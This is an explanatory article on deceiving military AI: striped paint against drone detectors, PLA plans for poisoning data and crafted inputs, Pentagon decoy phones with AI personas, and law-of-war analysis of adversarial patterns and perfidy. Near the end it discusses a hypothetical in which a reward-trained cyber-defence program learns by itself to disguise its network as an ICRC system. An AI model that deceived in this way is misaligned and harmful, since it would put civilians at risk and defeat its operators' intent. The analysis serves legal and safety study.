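Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly. The drone's owner would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the trucks' owner would change the paint, and the cycle would repeat. Brave1's spokesperson confirmed that Ukraine was continuously adapting but wouldn't give details.

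Whether the cycle favours the painters depends on how much work each step takes. According to Newdick, Schuyler Moore, the US Central Command technologist who had discussed tyres on bombers, warned that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on such changes for little gain. But Russia has to repaint each truck, while Ukraine can copy one retrained model to all its drones. Ukrainian developers can also add invented stripes and swirls to pictures of ordinary trucks instead of photographing every pattern, much as researchers improved a tank detector with synthetic camouflage. Training on many different patterns should teach the model to rely less on paint and more on shape, so the next design would probably disrupt detection less than the first.

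Newdick suggests teaching drones to look for the stripes, which would be a quicker response. He reasons that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so any striped vehicle would be hostile by default. Marijan disagrees, warning that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag similar-looking objects, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

Her warning is especially relevant to this campaign because RFE/RL reports that civilian and military vehicles share the roads. Suppose 1,000 civilian lorries and five striped military trucks use a road in a day, and 1% of the civilian lorries have bold stripes or lettering. A detector that treats stripes as proof of a military vehicle would flag 15 vehicles, ten of them civilian. On a track near the front with no civilian traffic, the same rule might make no such mistakes. An operator can correct the detector's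 mistakes, but only with a clear enough view and enough time to look. The paint could therefore endanger civilians even if it failed to protect the military trucks.

### Strikes on painted trucks

Ukrainian officers dismissed the paint soon after it appeared. On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a regiment of unmanned systems, promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos" whatever their paint. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) presents his promise as proof that the trucks are easy prey, but describes no strike on a striped truck. Six days later the Azov officer told Altman that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet. He may well have been right, but the paint had then been public for less than two weeks, and both officers had an interest in discouraging its use.

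Later public reports don't settle whether the stripes work. In July, the Radionavigation Laboratory still described them as an attempt to fool vision models, without saying how many drones they had fooled. No published count of trucks hit appears to distinguish striped ones from others.

Even a careful count of strikes could mislead. If 5% of trucks on the road had stripes and the paint made no difference, about 7 or 8 of 150 strikes would hit striped trucks. Three or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so that result would be only moderate evidence of protection. Published videos also show only a selection of events. Ukrainian units might prefer to show a burning striped truck to embarrass the painters, and a truck that a drone failed to detect produces no video. A useful comparison would need the number of painted and unpainted trucks that passed under the drones, and the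 software's detections before an operator intervened. Ukraine may have these records, but it has little reason to publish them.

### Tyres on bombers

In an earlier case, photographs showed that there were tyres on Russian bombers, but not whether the tyres had any effect. They first appeared in about August 2023, and a satellite photograph of 28 August shows them on the wings and the top of the fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base. Moore said in September 2024 that such tyres confuse many vision models. Her remark is good evidence that an informed official considered the effect real, but she didn't claim to know why Russian crews had put them there.

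On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small drones hidden in lorries. The attackers may have used vision software, so the attack might look like a test of the tyres. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the American research institute CSIS, reports that the attack used 117 drones and struck more than 40 aircraft. Planners had studied the same types of aircraft in Ukrainian museums to find their weak points, and probably used pictures of them to train models that would help operators aim.

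If so, the training pictures presumably showed aircraft without tyres, as in the situation Moore described. But operators flew the drones by live video over Russian mobile-phone networks, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. No public source confirms that software chose any target. CSIS doesn't mention tyres or compare covered aircraft with uncovered ones, so the raid can't show whether tyres would protect a bomber from a missile that finds its own target.

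Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases to create false targets, and shading on warships in Crimea to hide them by breaking up their silhouettes. The tyres may also be meant to hide real targets. An army that tries several cheap measures at once may not know which works, so their continued use is only weak evidence that any of them does.

### How jamming led to onboard vision

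Paint can mislead a drone only if the drone uses software to see, and electronic warfare is one reason more drones do. Kahn writes that drones led armies to invest in jamming, and better jamming led developers to build drones that can work without a radio link. According to 112.ua's *AI-Powered Ukrainian Drones Target Russian Supply Lines*, Russian systems can jam drone navigation more than 50 km from the front, and Ukraine is responding by putting more computing on board its drones.

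A drone is hardest to control by radio in the last part of an attack, when it is far from its operator and may be close to a jammer. Suppose it is 20 km from the operator's transmitter and 1 km from a jammer of the same power. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so the jamming arrives 400 times as strong as the commands. If software has already locked onto a truck in the camera's view, the drone can finish its approach without receiving any signal. It can also use its camera to navigate when its satellite receiver is jammed.

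Figures on the current scale of jamming are scarce. The Azov officer estimated in June 2026 that electronic warfare made up about 10% of Russia's counter-drone effort, and said it was a misconception that jamming was the main defence. His estimate reflects the kind of operations he knows, and the share of drones lost to jamming could differ from its share of the effort. If his own drones resist jamming well, Russia also has a reason to rely on other methods against them. He listed nets, interceptor drones, observation posts and people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. At that spacing, a 100 km road would need about 2,000 people at once, so paint costs little by comparison, even if it works only occasionally.

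He also said that a satellite navigation signal or a set of radio frequencies may work one month and be useless the next. An average for the whole war would not show these changes. He thinks units need their own workshops to modify drones because a drone model can become obsolete within three months.

Onboard vision is one of several answers to jamming. Some small drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without radio. The Azov unit added Starlink satellite terminals to its longer-range drones, along with other links that the officer kept secret. With any of these links, a person stays in contact with the drone and can recognise a striped truck. The officer said that AI also helps with navigation and finding targets, so his unit would have a use for it even without jamming.

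### Chinese doctrine and exercises

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a broader plan for deceiving an opponent's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a May 2025 article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, that recommends attacking the AI's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. The table compares each of these targets with the closest public tests.

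| Target | Methods in PLA writing | Closest public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, corrupted training examples, and coatings or emitters that imitate another vehicle | Planted triggers work on stored recordings, but a changing radio channel could erase them |
| Algorithms | Crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres that exploit a model's habits | Computed patterns work well on stored images and much less well on real vehicles |
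| Computing power | Physical and cyber attacks on data centres and links, and floods of electromagnetic noise | Floods of false boxes cause mostly small delays at realistic strengths |

The division is useful for planning because each target calls for a different defence. But the PLA's list mixes long-established methods, such as bombing a data centre or imitating a vehicle's heat, with others that have barely been used outside the laboratory. Inclusion on the list shows that PLA writers take a method seriously, but not that a unit can carry it out. Some PLA writing also concerns protecting China's own forces. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology, and proposed war games to practise overruling bad advice from software.

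In a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue side fired on what appeared to be Red's artillery and seemed to destroy it. When Blue's guns began to move, the controllers stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. Red's commander explained afterwards that he had set out decoy guns and false signatures of troops and units. These had fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue had given away its own positions by firing.

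The account shows that Chinese units practise against opponents with AI-assisted targeting, and that decoys can do more than draw fire. It is much weaker evidence of how the AI performed. Nobody has published what Blue's software did, how many decoys it classified as real or whether people checked them, and a decoy gun can deceive a human observer too. The controllers also decided which units counted as destroyed. To measure the software's part in the failure, they would have to repeat the exercise with the same decoys and analysts who had no AI.

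Other Chinese units train to recognise such deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, which pilots had to tell apart. A 2024 Chinese study proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship.

Chinese companies sell equipment for concealment and deception. Huaqin Technology offers camouflage against radar, infrared and visible light, and JX Gauss sells full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false radar targets. These catalogues show that suppliers expect customers, but they don't establish how well the products work.

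The PLA's purchase requests suggest that it could also be deceived. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many sought better ways to find American ships and submarines, combine data from different sensors and support targeting decisions. The researchers urge the United States to invest in deception and in ways to counter those sensors. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which points to experiments and prototypes rather than equipment ready for war. The collection leaves out classified purchases, so a technology's absence from it doesn't show that the PLA lacks that technology.

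### Decoy phones with artificial habits

The United States is also seeking ways to mislead opponents who use traffic analysis. In September 2026 Military Times reported that the Pentagon had asked small businesses for a device that imitates people's mobile phones. Phones constantly give off data such as their location and identity numbers, described in the request as "digital exhaust". An opponent with access to a foreign phone network can use these data to learn a unit's routine and notice changes, such as a burst of calls or a sudden silence, before a mission or an important visit.

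The device should generate signals for at least two AI-driven "personas", and eventually four or more, each with a realistic pattern of daily life. It should weigh less than two pounds (0.9 kg) and run for up to 36 hours on a battery. It should first defeat basic traffic analysis, and ultimately advanced AI that tracks behaviour. Small changes to a radio signal can't defeat either, because they leave the traffic pattern intact.

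Suppose 12 soldiers live in a house and switch off their phones before a mission. An analyst sees 12 phones go silent together. Three devices with four personas each could keep the number of active phones constant, provided that the personas' habits matched the soldiers'. But personas on the same device are always in the same place. This may look normal for four people asleep in a house, because phone networks often estimate positions only roughly, but four phones that travel by car to a shop and back without ever separating may look suspicious. The personas therefore need plausible movements as well as plausible calls, and a single device can't easily make four personas move separately.

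Imitating radio traffic is a much older tactic. In 1941 Japan used false signals to persuade American analysts that its fleet was still at home while the ships sailed for Pearl Harbor. Those signals had to convince people who studied a limited number of naval stations, whereas the new personas have to pass as ordinary phone users to software that can compare them with thousands of real ones.

Companies could apply from 23 September to 21 October. They would produce a design and algorithms in the first phase and a prototype only in the second, so the request is evidence of what the Pentagon fears and wants to buy, but not that a working system exists. According to the request, the technology could also protect companies from commercial espionage. If such devices became common, an opponent might start to treat ordinary phones as possible military decoys, which would put their owners at risk.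 The devices also raise the question of when imitating civilians is lawful.

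## Legal analysis: when deceiving a machine becomes unlawful

Soldiers may lawfully deceive their enemies in most ways, including by painting a truck to confuse a drone. The law of armed conflict prohibits only a few kinds of deception, mainly those that abuse the protection it gives to civilians, medical staff, the wounded and people who surrender. States wrote these rules with human observers in mind, and no treaty deals with patterns or signals that only a machine would misread. Lawyers therefore have to apply the older rules, and they disagree about several of the results.

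### Ruses, perfidy and protected emblems

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 37 permits ruses of war, which mislead an adversary without breaking any rule or inviting trust in legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* divides this prohibition into four elements, all of which are necessary:

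1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict itself provides, such as that of civilians or the wounded.
2. It invites the adversary to believe that he is entitled to this protection or has to give it to someone else.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
4. The adversary dies or suffers injury as a result. The ICRC also counts capture, but the United States does not accept that capture falls under the customary rule, which binds states outside the treaty. Damage to property alone is not enough.

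A unit that pretends to surrender and then shoots the soldiers who come to accept its surrender meets all four conditions for breaking the rule on perfidy. A unit that raises a white flag only to gain time harms nobody, so it does not break that rule, but it does violate Article 38, which prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent, the flag of truce and other protective signs and signals. A violation of Article 38 requires neither a victim nor a successful deception. The signals it covers include those that Article 18 lets armies assign to medical units and transports.

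### A missed tank and a civilian-looking radio

Paint that makes a detector miss a tank is camouflage, and therefore a lawful ruse. This is true even if a computer calculated the pattern or the tank is later used to kill someone, because the paint hides the tank without making it look legally protected.

A radio signal shaped to make a model label it civilian is harder to judge, though no public experiment has done this with a military signal. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, distinguishes blending into a civilian background from pretending to be a civilian. A soldier may hide among a city's buildings but may not pose as a resident to kill. This distinction is difficult to apply to networks, where nearly all the background is civilian. Price cites an estimate that about 98% of US government communications travel over civilian networks, so using one can hardly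 be unlawful in itself.

The lawfulness of the disguise therefore depends mostly on what the sender does with it. If a unit only wants to go unnoticed among thousands of phones, the disguise is close to camouflage. The decoy phones the Pentagon wants would probably fall into this category if they only hid a unit's routine. But suppose a unit drives up to a checkpoint, the guards hold their fire because their equipment identifies a civilian vehicle, and the unit then shoots them. If the guards believed the identification and the unit intended this, all four elements of perfidy are present. Article 38 prohibits copying a medical transport's identification signal in either case.

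### Soldiers labelled as Red Cross staff

Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute describes a harder case in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), an essay on the US Military Academy's legal blog Articles of War. Soldiers face an enemy tank that chooses its own targets. They put on sunglasses with a computed pattern that makes the tank label them as ICRC staff. The tank holds its fire, so the soldiers can walk up and destroy it.

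Kwik asks whether this is perfidy. It is not if the tank has no crew and nobody is nearby, whatever one thinks about deceiving machines, because the soldiers have destroyed only property. The prohibition can apply only if they also kill, injure or perhaps capture someone.

It is also unclear whether the soldiers have misused an emblem. Wearing a visible red cross would clearly break Article 38, but no person would see a red cross in the pattern on the sunglasses. Price suggests extending the rule to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine, which implies that the present rule does not cover them. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree on whether an email address that falsely appears to belong to the ICRC breaks the rule.

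### Whether a machine can have its confidence betrayed

The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether perfidy requires deceiving a human. In a case adapted from one of theirs, an attacker kills an official by sending his pacemaker malicious software disguised as an update from its civilian manufacturer. The majority considered this perfidy, but the minority thought that confidence requires human involvement.

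Price agrees with the minority, mainly because of the treaty's wording. Only a person can be an "adversary" whom someone kills or injures, and only a person has beliefs. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime also requires the deceiver to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price acknowledges that the result can seem arbitrary. The attacker commits perfidy if the official has to accept the update on his phone, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically, although the official dies in the same way in both cases.

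Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, also preferred the view that only a person can be deceived, though he noted that one could treat a machine as an extension of its owner's will. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, discussed a weapon programmed to hold its fire when it detects a white flag. She concluded that, as the law is currently understood, a machine has very little capacity, if any, to be deceived in the sense of Article 37.

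In June 2026, Kwik, Velenczei and Samuel White of UNSW Canberra argued for a broader reading in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in Articles of War. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill or injure the defenders. The three authors would ask whether the false signal made the target, human or machine, act as if it owed the convoy protection. If it did, they would treat this as reliance on the signal, even though software has no beliefs. Under a narrower reading, an army whose weapons respect medical signals more reliably would be easier to exploit, and so would have a reason to make its weapons ignore them.

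This is a good argument about the purpose of the rule, but it remains a proposal and fits poorly with the court's phrase "one or more persons". If states accepted it, a commander might violate Article 37 without committing the crime as the court defines it. Misusing recognised medical signals is unlawful anyway, so the dispute matters less for this convoy than for another of the paper's examples, in which a machine transmits what seems to be random noise and the enemy's model classifies it as a sign of a medical convoy.

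Having a human operator doesn't always resolve the question. If an operator cancels a strike because the screen shows a Red Cross label, the pattern has deceived a person. But if the software shows operators only what it classifies as military, they never see the disguised soldiers and form no belief about them, which is much like the case of the pacemaker that updates itself.

### A label the deceiver cannot see

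The soldiers with the sunglasses may not know why the tank doesn't fire at them, because their technicians can't see which label it has given them. Kwik therefore distinguishes between seeking a protected label and seeking any label other than "soldier", and thinks intent to abuse the law is easier to establish in the first case. This seems right for perfidy, because people can hardly intend to betray a trust they don't know they have invited. If they later capture a tank and find the label in its records, they can no longer claim they didn't know about it.

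How the technicians computed the pattern may also be evidence. A calculation that only lowers a detector's highest object score, like the one used for the printable patches described earlier, doesn't specify a wrong class. But if the technicians chose "medical" as the target class, they would find it hard to argue that the label was an accident.

### Civilians who are not there

A pattern could also make a model detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof of a military compound. The model's owner might then call off an attack because the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A pattern that only prevents an attack harms nobody on the other side, so it falls outside the prohibition of perfidy.

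Article 51 prohibits using the presence or movements of civilians to shield a military target. Kwik's first instinct is that the pattern does not amount to human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger. He compares it to a false rumour that civilians live beside an arms depot, but accepts that others could reasonably disagree. The pattern could still endanger civilians later, if the system's owner discovers that the 30 people on one roof were not real and then ignores a report of 30 real people on another.

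### Turtle figurines that a gun takes for rifles

Kwik mainly asks who must protect civilians when a deception causes someone else's weapon to fire. In a fictional case from his Articles of War essay, an army, Alpha, occupies a town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns that have never mistaken a resident for a soldier. Alpha's enemy, Beta, prints turtle figurines with a pattern that makes the guns' software classify them as rifles. A market vendor hands out the figurines, and the guns shoot dozens of people carrying them home. Alpha withdraws the guns after a media outcry.

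Kwik based the story on the printed turtle made by Athalye and colleagues and thinks it could happen today. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because Beta, unlike the researchers, would have to fool an unfamiliar detector with a small object carried along a street.

If Beta had hacked the guns and aimed them itself, it would be responsible for what they did. The turtles compromise Alpha's control of the guns without giving Beta control. Each side could therefore deny being the attacker, and neither side might take the precautions the law requires of an attacker.

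Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Handing out a figurine or sending computer code is not violent in itself, but many states and scholars treat a cyber operation as an attack if its violent effects were intended or foreseeable. Kwik proposes the same approach for computed patterns and altered training data. He sorts them by what the deceiver wants, then asks what harm the deceiver knows about or could reasonably foresee.

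| What the deceiver wants | Example | Is the deceiver attacking, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its owner's forces | A drone takes its own side's tanks for the enemy's | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | The turtles | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its shots on anything else | A swarm fires at tanks that are not there | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon makes errors of any kind | Altered training data lowers its accuracy | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
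| The weapon misses the deceiver's forces | Paint hides a tank | Normally no |

By this test, handing out the turtles is an attack that Beta carries out through Alpha's guns, and it violates the ban on attacking civilians. It would be an attack even if the guns never fired, because Beta intends to harm the civilians.

An attacker has to check that its targets are military, take all feasible precautions and refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Suppose a unit lays out a pattern to make a swarm waste 40 shots, and expects two to hit occupied houses. Under Kwik's test, the unit has to weigh that harm against the military advantage. If the pattern is only a countermeasure, the unit doesn't have to make this comparison, but it still has to take constant care to spare civilians. It may not use a pattern that would obviously make the swarm fire into a crowded street.

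Planting a trigger in a model is more likely to count as an attack than altering its training data, because the deceiver chooses when to set the trigger off. A deceiver who only alters the data seldom knows where or when the owner will use the model.

### Objections to Kwik's test

The *Oslo Manual* (2020), another non-binding expert study, would shift an attacker's duties to someone who interferes with a weapon if that person chooses its targets or intends it to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. It would not shift them if the person merely foresees indiscriminate fire. Kwik would shift them in that case too, because the weapon's owner often can't detect a computed pattern before it takes effect.

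William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, takes a narrower view in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. He thinks it is difficult to call it an attack if the state only deflects the missile without choosing a new target, and he considers the many cases in between unsettled. Kwik is helping to draft a manual on international law and AI in warfare, a project that runs until 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*.

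One of Kwik's examples raises a problem for his test. During the Second World War, Britain sent Germany false intelligence reports that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If the British could foresee this, the test would seem to make them the attackers of their own towns. Kwik applies the test only to countermeasures against AI, on the grounds that the AI's owners often can't detect them, but the Germans didn't detect the false reports either. The same logic could apply to a city that jams an incoming missile knowing that the missile will probably land in a suburb. Making the defenders weigh that harm might protect civilians, but it would greatly widen the usual meaning of "attack".

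Intent is also hard to prove. Kwik acknowledges that a deceiver can remove a pattern afterwards, and that probably only the weapon's owner can work out what went wrong. He expects his test to help mainly those who want to obey the law. The test is unclear when neither side can predict the outcome, as when someone inserts false messages into a swarm with no central control.

### What the weapon's owner owes civilians

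Even if Beta is the attacker, Alpha still has duties towards civilians, because under Article 51 one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations. According to Kwik, Alpha has to make its guns resistant to interference, monitor them and intervene if they unexpectedly endanger civilians. Article 36 also requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Kwik limits the owner's responsibility to attacks it could foresee and identify. An army that trained its guns on unchecked data from the internet would therefore be easier to blame than one whose careful checks missed a well-hidden trigger.

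Researchers have been publishing attacks with printed patterns for years, so an owner can hardly call such attacks unforeseeable, even if it couldn't have predicted the turtles. After the first shooting, Alpha would find it much harder to justify leaving the guns switched on. The owner's duties also apply when it retrains a detector to recognise a new disguise, since the retrained model may flag civilian vehicles.

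Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A high confidence score doesn't remove that doubt, because a fooled detector may label a turtle a rifle with a confidence of 0.9. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses using people as a "fail-safe" against such attacks. They would need a clear view and enough time, as drone operators do.

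### Software that imitates protected bodies unprompted

Software might also adopt an unlawful disguise without anyone instructing it to. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider programs that learn by trial and error to defend military networks. If developers reward such a program for reducing successful attacks, it might find in past records that attackers target ICRC systems less often, and disguise its own network as an ICRC system. Such programs can already create decoys to confuse intruders, but Kwik and Wiese report no case of one imitating the ICRC.

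On one initial view, the operators' ignorance would make no legal difference, because the ban on misusing emblems requires neither intent nor a result. It also would not matter whether the disguise fooled a person or another program. On the same view, a program may pose as an ordinary civilian network if it does so purely in defence. Lawyers disagree about whether it may pose as an enemy network, and it is unclear whether a network address or other technical data can count as a protected sign.

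White, Kwik and Velenczei's 2026 proposal on perfidy covers only deliberate deception by a system's designers or operators. They leave open what should happen when software discovers the tactic by itself. They also warn that a state could pass off a planned deception as an accident of training. Investigators would probably need access to the software and its design history to test such a claim.

Kwik and Wiese suggest training these programs not to imitate protected names, signs and addresses. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem with a certificate that software can check, and the emblem has been tested at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre. Certificates could expose a false ICRC server, but they wouldn't stop a camera's software from mistaking a soldier in patterned sunglasses for Red Cross staff.
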